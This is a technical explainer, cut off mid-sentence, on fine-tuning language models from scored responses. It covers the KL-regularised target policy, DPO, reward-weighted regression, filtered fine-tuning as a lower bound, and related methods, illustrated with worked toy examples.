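# Fine-tuning language models on responses with scalar rewards

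## Scored responses and the policy they define

A large language model is a neural network that writes text. It first learns to predict the next word over a very large corpus. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further to answer questions, follow instructions or write working code. Much of this later training depends on judgements of quality, which are often numbers. For example, a grader might give an answer four points out of five, or a program might pass seven of its ten tests.

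There are two well-established ways to train on such judgements. In online reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new responses during training, a scorer rates each one, and the training algorithm shifts the model towards those that scored well. In preference learning, the developer turns the judgements into pairs, each with a better and a worse response to the same prompt, and trains the model to favour the better one. A smaller family of methods uses the scores directly to fit the model to a stored set of responses, with a loss not much more complicated than that of ordinary supervised learning. These losses differ a good deal, but most have the same target distribution over responses, which depends only on the scores, the starting model and a single tuning constant.

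### Policies, log-probabilities and rewards

A prompt x is the text a user gives the model, and a response y is the text the model writes back. The model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, π(y|x). The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, which is called a policy in reinforcement learning. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to compute with, so training code uses the log-probability, log π(y|x), which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.

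Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to change a policy. The developer collects responses worth imitating and adjusts the model's parameters to raise their log-probability, which means minimising −log π(y|x) averaged over the dataset. The loss gives every response the same weight, regardless of quality. The resulting model usually serves as the fixed reference policy, π₀. The next stage of training starts from π₀ and keeps the new policy close to it.

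A reward r(x,y) is one number that rates a response y to a prompt x. It may come from a person, from a second neural network trained to predict human ratings (a reward model), or from a program. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) describes the type of program now most common in training on mathematics, called a verifier. It extracts the final answer from the response and returns 1 if the answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. A scored response consists of a prompt, a response and its reward.

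Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, A, B, C and D. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a grader gives them rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3. The reference policy therefore ranks the responses in reverse order of reward, and its average reward is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.0.

### Why score rather than compare

Some datasets hold several scored responses for each prompt. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) contains 63,967 prompts, each answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 rated the four responses side by side, from 1 to 5 on each of four qualities, and averaging the four ratings gives one reward per response. Other datasets hold a single response and a single reward per prompt, such as the logs of a deployed chatbot whose users can press thumbs up (a reward of 1) or thumbs down. Richemond, Tang and colleagues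 (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, argue that such data is far more abundant than pairwise comparisons, because ordinary users produce it in passing while comparisons generally need paid raters. They add that comparing gets harder as models improve, because the rater has to choose between two strong answers.

With several responses per prompt there is also a matter of counting. Rating K responses takes K judgements, whereas comparing each with every other takes K(K−1)/2, as Chen, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*. For four responses that is 4 against 6, which hardly matters; for ten it is 10 against 45. (A rater who assumes that preferences are consistent can sort the responses with fewer comparisons than that, so the count is an upper limit.)

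More importantly, a preference pair doesn't record how much better one response is than the other. "D is better than C" and "D is better than A" look identical in a preference dataset, although D beats C by one point and A by three. Turning a score into a yes-or-no reward loses similar information. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the effect in a task outside language, drawing a box around an object in a photograph, where the natural reward is the degree of overlap between the drawn box and the true one. Training on the amount of overlap gave boxes with an overlap above 0.75 in about 63% of cases. Training on a yes-or-no reward for an overlap above 0.5 gave such boxes in only 30%, because a barely acceptable box and a nearly perfect one earned the same reward. Both methods produced boxes with an overlap above 0.5 in about 78% of cases.

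In experiments on a variety of tasks, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found that a single score was often much noisier than a single comparison. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out that people make different kinds of errors when they score than when they compare. Scores therefore don't necessarily contain at least as much information as comparisons, even though anyone can sort scores into an order.

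Coarse scales can also hide preferences between responses that receive the same score. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate two responses on a five-point scale and then choose between them, with no option to call a tie. The strength of preference correlated closely with the difference in helpfulness scores (0.90), but where the two scores were equal, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases. Models used as judges show the same weakness. On a dataset of human ratings of emotional response, *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) reports that a scale built from five models' pairwise comparisons agreed with people 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points more often than direct scoring did. Some of that gap probably comes from pooling five judges,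 since single judges making comparisons fell up to two points short of the pooled scale. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) develops a sensible way to combine the two methods, using cheap ratings to find the top contenders and comparisons to order them.

This advantage, though, applies only to comparisons that somebody actually made. Pairs that a developer creates by sorting existing scores keep all the noise in the scores but lose their magnitudes. When the reward is already a number, such as a test suite's pass rate or a reward model's output, the case for keeping it as a number looks strong.

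### The regularised objective and its solution

In the toy case, a policy that only maximises its average reward would write D every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and stress that it happens even when the reward has no faults. Even if D is the best response, a language model that writes only D has lost the variety and calibrated uncertainty it started with. Faults in the reward make the problem worse, because a reward model is accurate mainly on text similar to its training data.

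The usual remedy is to charge the policy for leaving the reference policy. The charge uses the log-ratio, the logarithm of the policy's probability of a response divided by the reference policy's probability of it. The average log-ratio over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π‖π₀). It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. For one prompt, the KL-regularised objective is

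J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where E averages over responses y drawn from π, and the temperature β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. (Chen and colleagues write α for this constant and Richemond and colleagues write τ.) At β = 1 the policy that always writes D scores 3 − log(1/0.1) = 0.70. The untouched reference policy scores 1.0, so total collapse onto the best response is worse than no training at all.

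The best policy under J has a closed form, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the derivation that most later work on language models cites. Writing the divergence as an average puts both terms under one expectation:

J(π) = E[ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ].

Taking out a factor of −β and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J(π) = −β E[ log( π(y|x) / ( π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) ) ) ].

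The expression now compares π with the quantity π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β). That quantity is positive for every response but is not a probability distribution, because over all responses it adds up to some number other than one. That number is the normalising constant, or partition function:

Z(x) = Σ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), with the sum running over every possible response y.

Dividing by it yields a proper distribution, the target policy:

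π⋆(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Substituting π⋆ into the objective leaves log Z(x) as a separate term, and

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π⋆).

The first term does not involve π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π⋆. So the target policy π⋆ is the unique maximiser, and the objective's maximum is V(x) = β log Z(x), called the soft value. The derivation requires Z(x) to be finite, which holds whenever the reward has an upper bound.

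For the toy case at β = 1 the numbers are:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Product | Target probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.400 | 0.085 | −1.55 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.815 | 0.173 | −0.55 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 7.39 | 1.478 | 0.314 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.1 | 3 | 20.09 | 2.009 | 0.427 | 1.45 |

The products add up to Z ≈ 4.70, and the soft value is log 4.70 ≈ 1.55. The last column follows a simple rule. Taking logarithms in the formula for π⋆ and rearranging gives

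log( π⋆(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) = ( r(x,y) − V(x) ) / β,

so at the optimum a response's log-ratio is its reward minus the soft value, in units of β. A response gains probability if its reward exceeds V(x) and loses probability otherwise. The bar is higher than one might expect. The reference policy's average reward is 1.0, but the soft value is 1.55, so a response worth 1.3 would be better than average and still lose ground. Several of the methods for scored responses amount to different ways of making this one equation hold.

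The soft value also differs from the target policy's average reward, which here is 2.08. The difference, 0.54, is the penalty for the target policy's distance from the reference. The word "value" can refer to either quantity, and *BASIS* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses it for the average reward.

The last form of the objective also shows that a policy's shortfall from the best attainable score is exactly β times its KL divergence from the target. At β = 1, the reference policy falls short by 0.55 and the all-D policy by 0.85. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this identity to treat learning a nearly optimal policy and learning the target distribution as one problem. If a network cannot represent π⋆ exactly, maximising J over the policies it can represent still means finding the one with the smallest KL(π‖π⋆), as Dymetman (2026)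 shows in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the exponential form to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, to control theory in the mid-2000s and to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning around 2010, and remarks that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

### What the scale of the rewards and the temperature do

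Suppose a lenient grader adds the same constant c to every reward for a prompt. This multiplies both the numerator of π⋆(y|x) and each term in the sum for Z(x) by exp(c/β), so the factor cancels. The soft value rises by c, but the target policy does not change. Rafailov and colleagues prove this for any shift that depends only on the prompt, so a grader can be lenient on one prompt and harsh on the next without changing the target. The target depends on the rewards only through differences between rewards for the same prompt.

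Multiplying every reward by a changes the exponent to a·r/β, which is the exponent for the original rewards at temperature β/a. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) shows the same equivalence by dividing the objective by the reward scale, which leaves the ratio of penalty to scale as the only free quantity. Doubling the rewards in the toy case therefore has the same effect on the target as halving β.

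The effect of β therefore depends on the scale of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default. If the reward is a pass rate between 0 and 1, this value raises the probability of a perfect program relative to a useless one by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000. If the reward runs from 1 to 5, the same β raises the probability of the best response relative to the worst by a factor of exp(40), which is more than 10¹⁷.

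The toy case shows the whole range:

| Temperature β | A | B | C | D | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.360 | 0.298 | 0.220 | 0.122 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.314 | 0.427 | 1.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.041 | 0.203 | 0.749 | 1.99 |
| 0.1 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 2.77 |

As β grows, the penalty dominates, so the target policy approaches the reference policy and the soft value approaches the reference policy's average reward of 1.0. As β shrinks, the reward dominates, so the target concentrates on the best response and the soft value approaches the highest reward, 3. The change is abrupt because equal steps in reward multiply the odds by equal factors. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a very small β, such as 0.001, leaves effectively a single solution. On this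 account, a trained model may lose variety even when the optimiser has found exactly the policy that the objective specifies.

Two responses with equal rewards receive the same exponential factor, so their relative probability under the target is the same as under the reference policy at any positive temperature. If C also had a reward of 3, the target would approach two thirds for C and one third for D as β approached zero, because the reference policy makes C twice as likely. With rewards of 0 and 1, this limit is the reference policy restricted to correct responses, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. In the C and D example, if β is exactly zero, every mixture of the two earns the maximum reward of 3, so the objective does not favor any one of them.

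Korbak and colleagues interpret the target policy as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward exp(r/β) as the evidence. In the toy case, the prior odds of D against A are 1 to 4, the evidence favours D by a factor of exp(3) ≈ 20, and the posterior odds are about 5 to 1. The temperature determines how far to trust the evidence. When the penalty is strong, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says, "the update is modest". The equivalence is undisputed. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves it again in a few lines and notes that the same argument underlies variational inference, a standard technique for approximating posteriors.

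It is less clear how much this interpretation explains. Its main attraction is that it separates the choice of target from the choice of method for reaching it, which is how scored-response methods have developed. But Korbak and colleagues concede that it gives little help in choosing hyperparameters, such as β.

### The normalising constant and direct preference optimisation

Z is quick to compute with four responses, but infeasible for real text. Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, and a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of length 100 alone. Each prompt needs its own sum.

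Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over responses drawn from the reference policy, so it can in principle be estimated by sampling, but rare, high-reward responses contribute much of that average. In the toy case, D makes up a tenth of the reference policy's output but 43% of Z, and ten draws would miss it about one time in three. A small β makes sampling impractical. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, consider rewards with a standard normal distribution at β = 0.1 and find that a usable estimate would take roughly 10⁴⁰ samples. The responses that matter most to the average then lie around ten standard deviations above the mean, so sampling will in practice never find one. Real rewards have limits, so this is an extreme case.

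Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 and tested on models of up to 6 billion parameters, avoids the constant by subtraction. It starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of how people choose between two items: the probability that a person prefers response w to response l is σ(r(x,w) − r(x,l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. At the optimum each reward equals β times the log-ratio plus V(x). Both responses answer the same prompt, so V(x) is the same for both and drops out of the difference. What remains is a loss that training code can compute directly from a winning response w and a losing response l:

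L = −log σ( β [ log( π(w|x) / π₀(w|x) ) − log( π(l|x) / π₀(l|x) ) ] ).

Each training step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, and the update is stronger when the policy currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. The procedure needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Much of the later work on scored responses tries to keep that simplicity while making use of the scores.

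Whether DPO can recover the size of a score difference depends on where its pairs come from. If many people compare D with C and 73% choose D, the loss is lowest when β times the gap between the two log-ratios is 1, because σ(1) ≈ 0.73. The frequency of choices therefore preserves the one-point difference. If a developer instead builds the pairs by sorting scores, D beats C every time, and the loss keeps falling however wide the gap gets. The same happens with D and A, so the data no longer distinguish a one-point difference from a three-point difference.

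Chen and colleagues describe a common way of preparing such pairs that loses still more information. It pairs the best response to each prompt with one of the others at random and discards the rest. In the toy case, C then appears only as the loser, so every step that involves C lowers its probability, even though the target policy raises it from 0.2 to 0.314. Matrenok and colleagues describe the general problem, which is that a relative signal pushes down one response in a pair even when both are better than what the model currently writes.

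Some objectives cancel Z(x). Others estimate it, learn V(x) as a separate function, or reshape the rewards so that Z(x) is known in advance.

### Where the responses come from

The target policy depends on the reference policy, the rewards and β, but not on who wrote the training responses. The losses do depend on who wrote them, because each loss averages over the distribution the responses came from, called the data distribution, which may be quite different from π₀.

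On-policy data consists of samples from the current policy, so it stops being on-policy as soon as the policy changes. Off-policy data comes from an earlier version of the policy or from a different one. Offline data is a fixed dataset from any source that isn't added to during training. UltraFeedback is offline data. Its responses come from 17 models, which may not include the one a developer wants to train. Even a dataset that holds A, B, C and D once each gives each response a probability of 0.25, so a plain average of exp(r) over it is 7.80, while Z is 4.70.

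Standard online algorithms, such as PPO and GRPO, sample from the policy before each update. Matrenok and colleagues point out a drawback, which is that the developer has to run the model for generation alongside training. Reusing old samples would avoid this work, but the algorithm must then correct for the fact that a different policy produced them. It does this by importance sampling, which weights each response by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. For samples from the reference policy to stand in for samples from the target, D would need a weight of 4.27 and A a weight of 0.21. For a long response, the weight is a product over hundreds of tokens and can become extremely large or close to zero. Richemond and colleagues cite the resulting variance as a reason to prefer an objective that doesn't need this correction.

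Regression on the log-ratio is the clearest example of an objective that can in principle use responses from any source, because the equation that ties a response's log-ratio to its reward holds for each response separately. The source matters somewhat even for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues assume pairs sampled from the reference policy, and when a public dataset came from a model they did not have, they first fine-tuned on the dataset's preferred responses so that the reference policy would resemble the data. The objectives for scored responses approach the target policy in different ways, and they differ in how much a mismatch between the reference policy and the data affects them.

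## Weighting the likelihood by the reward

Supervised fine-tuning treats an excellent answer and a barely acceptable one alike. The smallest change that lets the scores matter is to multiply each response's log-probability by a weight w(x,y), which depends on the reward and is never negative. The loss becomes

L(π) = −E[ w(x,y) log π(y|x) ],

where E averages over prompts and over responses from the data distribution μ. In code this takes one extra multiplication per response, and the rest of the training loop stays the same.

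For a single prompt, the policy that minimises this loss has a simple form. Dividing μ(y|x) w(x,y) by its total over all responses gives a probability distribution, and the loss is proportional to the cross-entropy between that distribution and π. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is

π(y|x) = μ(y|x) w(x,y) / Σ μ(y′|x) w(x,y′).

The fitted model therefore reproduces the data distribution with each response's probability scaled up or down by its weight, so the choice of weights determines which distribution the model imitates.

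### Three ways to turn a score into a weight

Filtering gives a weight of 1 to every response whose reward reaches a threshold and 0 to the rest. Linear weighting uses the reward itself, w = r, so it requires nonnegative rewards. Exponential weighting uses w = exp(r/β), where β is the temperature. A common variant uses w = exp((r − b(x))/β), where b(x) is a baseline, usually the average reward for the prompt x. The difference r − b(x) is the response's advantage.

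If the training responses are samples from the reference policy, the weightings lead to these policies in the toy case:

| Weighting | A | B | C | D | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Keep rewards of 2 or more | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2.33 |
| Linear | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Linear, after adding 1 to every reward | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
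| Exponential, β = 1 | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.314 | 0.427 | 2.08 |
| Exponential, after adding 1 to every reward | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.314 | 0.427 | 2.08 |

(The last column uses the original rewards throughout.)

Filtering is the most widely used of the three. In STaR (2022), RAFT (2023) and ReST (2023), a model writes several responses to each prompt, a verifier or reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the ones that pass. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues remark in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) that methods such as STaR and ReST differ mainly in which data they include. Filtering reaches the highest average reward in the table, but it ignores differences in reward among the responses it keeps. C remains twice as likely as D, as it was under the reference policy, although D scored higher. This doesn't matter with a yes-or-no reward, for which filtering and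 linear weighting are the same.

The weakness of linear weighting is that its result depends on where the reward scale starts. Scoring from 1 to 4 instead of 0 to 3 expresses the same opinions but changes the fitted policy a good deal. Adding a constant c to the reward r makes the weight r + c, and the c term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on all the data, which pulls the policy back towards the data distribution. The result is a mixture of the unshifted linear solution and the data distribution, in the ratio of the average reward to c. Here both are 1, so the shifted row is exactly halfway between the linear row and the reference policy. Le Roux and colleagues prove more generally that adding a constant to the rewards adds a KL penalty for leaving the sampling distribution, with a strength equal to the constant.

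Exponential weights don't have this problem, because the constant cancels, as it does in the target policy.

### From expectation-maximisation to the target policy

Weighting by reward is older than language models. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, studied a procedure that Hinton had proposed in 1989 and gave conditions under which it always raises the average reward, even when it changes the parameters by large amounts. Their proof maps the procedure onto expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden.

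In the toy case, suppose a user is satisfied with a response with probability r/3, so never with A and always with D. If we learn that the user was satisfied, but not which response the model wrote, then by Bayes' rule the probability of each response is proportional to π₀(y|x) r(x,y), which gives 0, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Calculating these probabilities is the expectation step. The maximisation step fits a new policy to them by maximum likelihood, which gives the linear row of the table. The algorithm then repeats both steps from the new policy.

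Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal brought the method to robot control in *Reinforcement learning by reward-weighted regression for operational space control* (2007). They generalised Dayan and Hinton's framework and reduced learning from immediate rewards to a weighted regression problem. Treating a reward as a probability requires it to be positive, so later authors often exponentiated the reward. The name "reward-weighted regression" now covers both the linear and the exponential versions.

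For language models, there is a better reason to use the exponential. It follows from fitting the target policy π⋆ directly. Minimising KL(π⋆‖π) over π means minimising

KL(π⋆‖π) = Σ π⋆(y|x) log π⋆(y|x) − Σ π⋆(y|x) log π(y|x).

The first sum does not involve π. Substituting the formula for π⋆ into the second gives

Σ π₀(y|x) [ exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x) ] log π(y|x) = E[ exp((r(x,y) − V(x))/β) log π(y|x) ],

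where the average on the right is over samples from the reference policy and V(x) = β log Z(x) is the soft value. Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising a weighted log-likelihood, with the exponentiated reward as the weight. The model never has to generate anything during training, because all the samples come from π₀.

Fitting by weighted likelihood minimises KL(π⋆‖π), whereas a policy's shortfall on the regularised objective is β KL(π‖π⋆). Both divergences are zero only when π = π⋆, so a model flexible enough to represent π⋆ should reach it under either. If the model can't represent π⋆, the best approximation depends on which divergence is minimised. KL(π⋆‖π) becomes very large if π gives almost no probability to a response that is common under π⋆, so weighted likelihood tends to spread probability over the whole target distribution. KL(π‖π⋆) penalises such omissions less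 and can favour a policy that covers part of the target well.

The soft value in the exponent scales all of a prompt's weights equally, so it makes no difference when training on a single prompt. When many prompts share one set of parameters, it sets how much each prompt counts. Without it, each prompt counts in proportion to Z(x), so if a grader scores every response to one prompt three points higher, that prompt counts about 20 times as much at β = 1.

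Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (AWR), remove this leniency by subtracting a baseline from the return, which is the total reward from each point onwards. AWR alternates between fitting a value function, which serves as the baseline, to the observed returns and fitting the policy by regression with weights exp((return − value)/β). Their derivation limits how far the new policy may move from the one that collected the data. β is the Lagrange multiplier for that limit, although in practice they choose a fixed value for it by hand. In their experiments on simulated control tasks, the baseline improved results considerably.

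For a language model that writes one response and receives one reward, AWR's value is the average reward for the prompt, which is close but not equal to the soft value. In the toy case, the average is 1.0 and the soft value is 1.55, so the weights average 1.73 instead of 1. Prompts whose responses vary widely in quality therefore still count for more than prompts whose responses are about equally good.

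Exponential weights can also favour a response with noisy rewards over one with a higher average reward. Suppose one response always earns 2, while another earns 0 or 3 with equal chance, for an average of 1.5. At β = 1, the first response's weight is exp(2) ≈ 7.4, but the second's averages (1 + 20.1)/2 ≈ 10.5, so training favours the second response. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio et al., 2021) shows more generally that transforming the rewards can change which policy is optimal, contrary to a claim in the 2007 work, so it analyses only linear weights. The derivation from π⋆ avoids this problem only if r is the response's true average score rather than a single noisy rating.

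### How many responses the weights leave in use

A weighted dataset can be much smaller than it appears. If one response in a batch has nearly all the weight, the gradient comes almost entirely from that response, and the others cost memory and computation for nothing. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

N_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size equals the number of responses when all the weights are equal, and 1 when one response has all the weight. Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change it.

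For a batch that holds A, B, C and D once each, the normalised exponential weights are:

| Temperature β | A | B | C | D | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 3.95 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | above 0.9999 | 1.0 |

At β = 1 about half the batch is doing useful work. At β = 0.1 the loss is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on D alone. (The weights at β = 1 also differ from the target policy, which gives D only 0.427, because a batch with one copy of each response is not a sample from π₀. A later section compares how much this matters for different losses.)

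Larger batches have limited benefit. Even with many samples from the reference policy, the effective share is 41% at β = 1 and falls to 10% at β = 0.1, which is the share of responses that are D. With four samples, the chance of drawing no D is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. When that happens, the weights concentrate on the best response in the batch, even if it is mediocre.

Very large weights can also make single gradient steps too big, so Peng and colleagues cap the weights. The cap stabilises training, but it gives every response that reaches it the same weight, which again removes the differences among the best responses.

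### Filtered training as a lower bound on expected reward

Filtered fine-tuning seems cruder than reinforcement learning, yet there is an argument that the two are closely related. It uses the expected reward without any KL penalty, U(π) = E[r(x,y)] for y from π, and assumes that no reward is negative. Importance sampling rewrites U as an average over the reference policy:

U(π) = E₀[ ( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) r(x,y) ],

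where E₀ averages over responses from π₀. For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u, with equality only at u = 1. Putting the probability ratio in place of u gives

U(π) ≥ E₀[ r(x,y) ] + E₀[ r(x,y) log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ].

The only part of the right-hand side that training can change is E₀[r log π], the linearly weighted log-likelihood. Linear weighting therefore maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. For a reward of 0 or 1, let p be the reference policy's success rate and let E₊ average over its successful responses. The bound becomes

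U(π) ≥ p + p E₊[ log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) ],

and maximising it is supervised fine-tuning on filtered data.

*Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) presents this argument for language models, building on earlier work in robotics. The main text omits the constants and gives, in effect, U(π) ≥ p E₊[log π(y|x)]. This bound is uninformative because a log-probability is never positive and a success rate is never negative, so it holds for every policy, including one that always fails. The bound with the constants, derived in an appendix, is informative. It equals p at π = π₀, so any increase in the filtered log-likelihood from that point guarantees a success rate above p.

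In the toy case, count C and D as successes, so p = 0.3. Filtered training raises their probabilities to 2/3 and 1/3, which makes the true success rate 1. Both probabilities have grown by a factor of 3.33, so the bound is only 0.3 × (1 + log 3.33) = 0.66. The gap grows as the policy moves away from the reference, because u grows much faster than 1 + log u. On a hard prompt with p = 0.01, the bound cannot exceed 0.056, even for a policy that always succeeds.

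A loose bound is harmless if the policy that maximises it also maximises the expected reward, which is true here but not with graded rewards. There, the linear solution has the highest possible bound, 1.61, and an average reward of 2.0. The policy that always writes D has an average reward of 3, but its bound is minus infinity because it gives no probability to B and C, which have positive rewards.

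The same problem arises when success is random, even if rewards are only 0 or 1. Qin and Springenberg consider a choice between two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the right lever always does. A reference policy that picks at random succeeds twice as often with the right lever. A model trained on the successes therefore pulls the right lever two thirds of the time and gets an average reward of 5/6, although it could get 1 by always pulling the right lever.

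### Tightening the bound

The bound is loose because it compares π with a reference policy that never moves. Qin and Springenberg introduce another distribution, q, which can follow π during training:

U(π) ≥ E₀[ ( q(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) r(x,y) ( 1 + log( π(y|x) / q(y|x) ) ) ].

Setting q = π₀ gives the ordinary bound, and setting q = π makes the two sides equal. In importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning (iw-SFT), q is a slightly out-of-date copy of the model being trained. The algorithm weights each successful response by q/π₀ and recomputes this weight as q changes.

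These weights let old samples from π₀ stand in for fresh samples from q, so iw-SFT approximates another round of generating and filtering without generating new samples. In the lever example, each update of q doubles the odds in favour of the right lever, from 2:1 to 4:1 and so on, and the policy approaches the optimum. As usual with importance sampling, the weights vary more and the effective sample size shrinks as q moves further from π₀. Qin and Springenberg therefore clip and smooth the weights, which loosens the bound somewhat.

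The iw-SFT paper tests the method on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 2024 model, with 1,000 curated reasoning traces. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same traces reached 56.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and 60.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With importance weights, the scores were 66.7% and 64.1%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the first gain amounts to three problems. The experiment also departs from the theory by using the starting model as a stand-in for π₀, because the traces came from Google's Gemini, whose probabilities weren't available. The results show that the reweighting can help, but they can't show that a tighter bound is the reason.

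Graded scores fit the same framework. Qin and Springenberg sample each response once for every quality threshold it passes. In the toy case, with a threshold just below each of 1, 2 and 3, this reproduces the linear weights. In simulated locomotion, where the data came from a mixture of better and worse policies, this scored higher than plain filtering on all three tasks. For a walking robot, the score rose from 58.8 to 66.2 (standard deviations 7.3 and 5.5), and importance weights raised it further to 75.8. On data from expert policies, neither method made much difference, presumably because quality varied little.

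*On the Generalization of SFT* proposes a simpler reweighting, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability of that token. This is meant to stop very unlikely tokens from dominating the gradient. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) analyse a version for whole responses and treat it as a particular choice of q. They claim to prove that DFT's bound is strictly tighter than that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning whenever the policy's probabilities vary across the training responses.

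The proof doesn't establish this, because it compares the two bounds after dropping their constants, and the constants differ. When the policy still equals the reference policy, the ordinary bound is exact, so no other bound can be tighter. In the toy case with C and D as successes, the ordinary bound at that point is 0.30, which equals the true success rate, and DFT's bound is −0.25.

Zhu and colleagues have a stronger case that DFT drifts, which is its main weakness. Weighting a response's log-probability gradient by its probability gives the gradient of the probability itself. DFT therefore raises the average probability of the training responses, and that average is highest when the policy puts all its probability on the most common one. In the filtered toy data, C is twice as common as D, so the whole-response version of DFT would end up with a policy that produces only C, even though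 D has the higher reward. The model concentrates on responses that were already likely, which increases their weight at the next step.

Their remedy, anchored supervised fine-tuning (ASFT), adds a penalty λ KL(π₀‖π) to the DFT loss, with λ = 0.05 in the main experiments and the original model as π₀. With 10,000 medical training questions and LLaMA-2-7B, a model from 2023, the average scores on three medical benchmarks were:

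| Method | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 31.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 33.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning with a KL penalty | 31.0 |
| DFT | 29.2 |
| ASFT | 42.0 |

The penalty alone did not help and DFT alone made results worse, so the gain appears to come from combining them. On mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B, the results are less consistent. ASFT scored 28.8% to DFT's 27.8% with 10,000 training examples, 27.2% to 27.7% with 30,000, and 30.5% to 26.0% with 100,000. The iw-SFT baseline is also uncertain, since Zhu and colleagues report two different medical averages for it on the same model, 33.0% and 36.3%. Keeping the original model in memory to compute the penalty raised memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes. Training small adapter matrices instead of all the weights reduced this to 41 gigabytes, with an average score of 39.5%.

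### Direct Advantage Regression

The methods so far can all work from a fixed dataset. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the weighted likelihood but generates fresh responses at every step. This is a problem for exponential weighting because the tilts accumulate if each round samples from the latest policy πₜ and weights by exp(r/β). Running n exact rounds at temperature β then gives the same policy as one round at β/n. Two rounds at β = 1 raise D from 0.427 to 0.749. With enough rounds, the policy collapses onto the best response and the original reference policy no longer affects it.

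Direct Advantage Regression (DAR) therefore uses two penalties, one for leaving the fixed reference policy and one for leaving the current policy. Writing β for the strength of the first and γ for the second (He and colleagues write α and β), each round maximises

E[ A(x,y) ] − β KL(π‖π₀) − γ KL(π‖πₜ),

where A is the advantage. Solving this and fitting the solution by weighted likelihood, as for π⋆ above, gives each sampled response the weight

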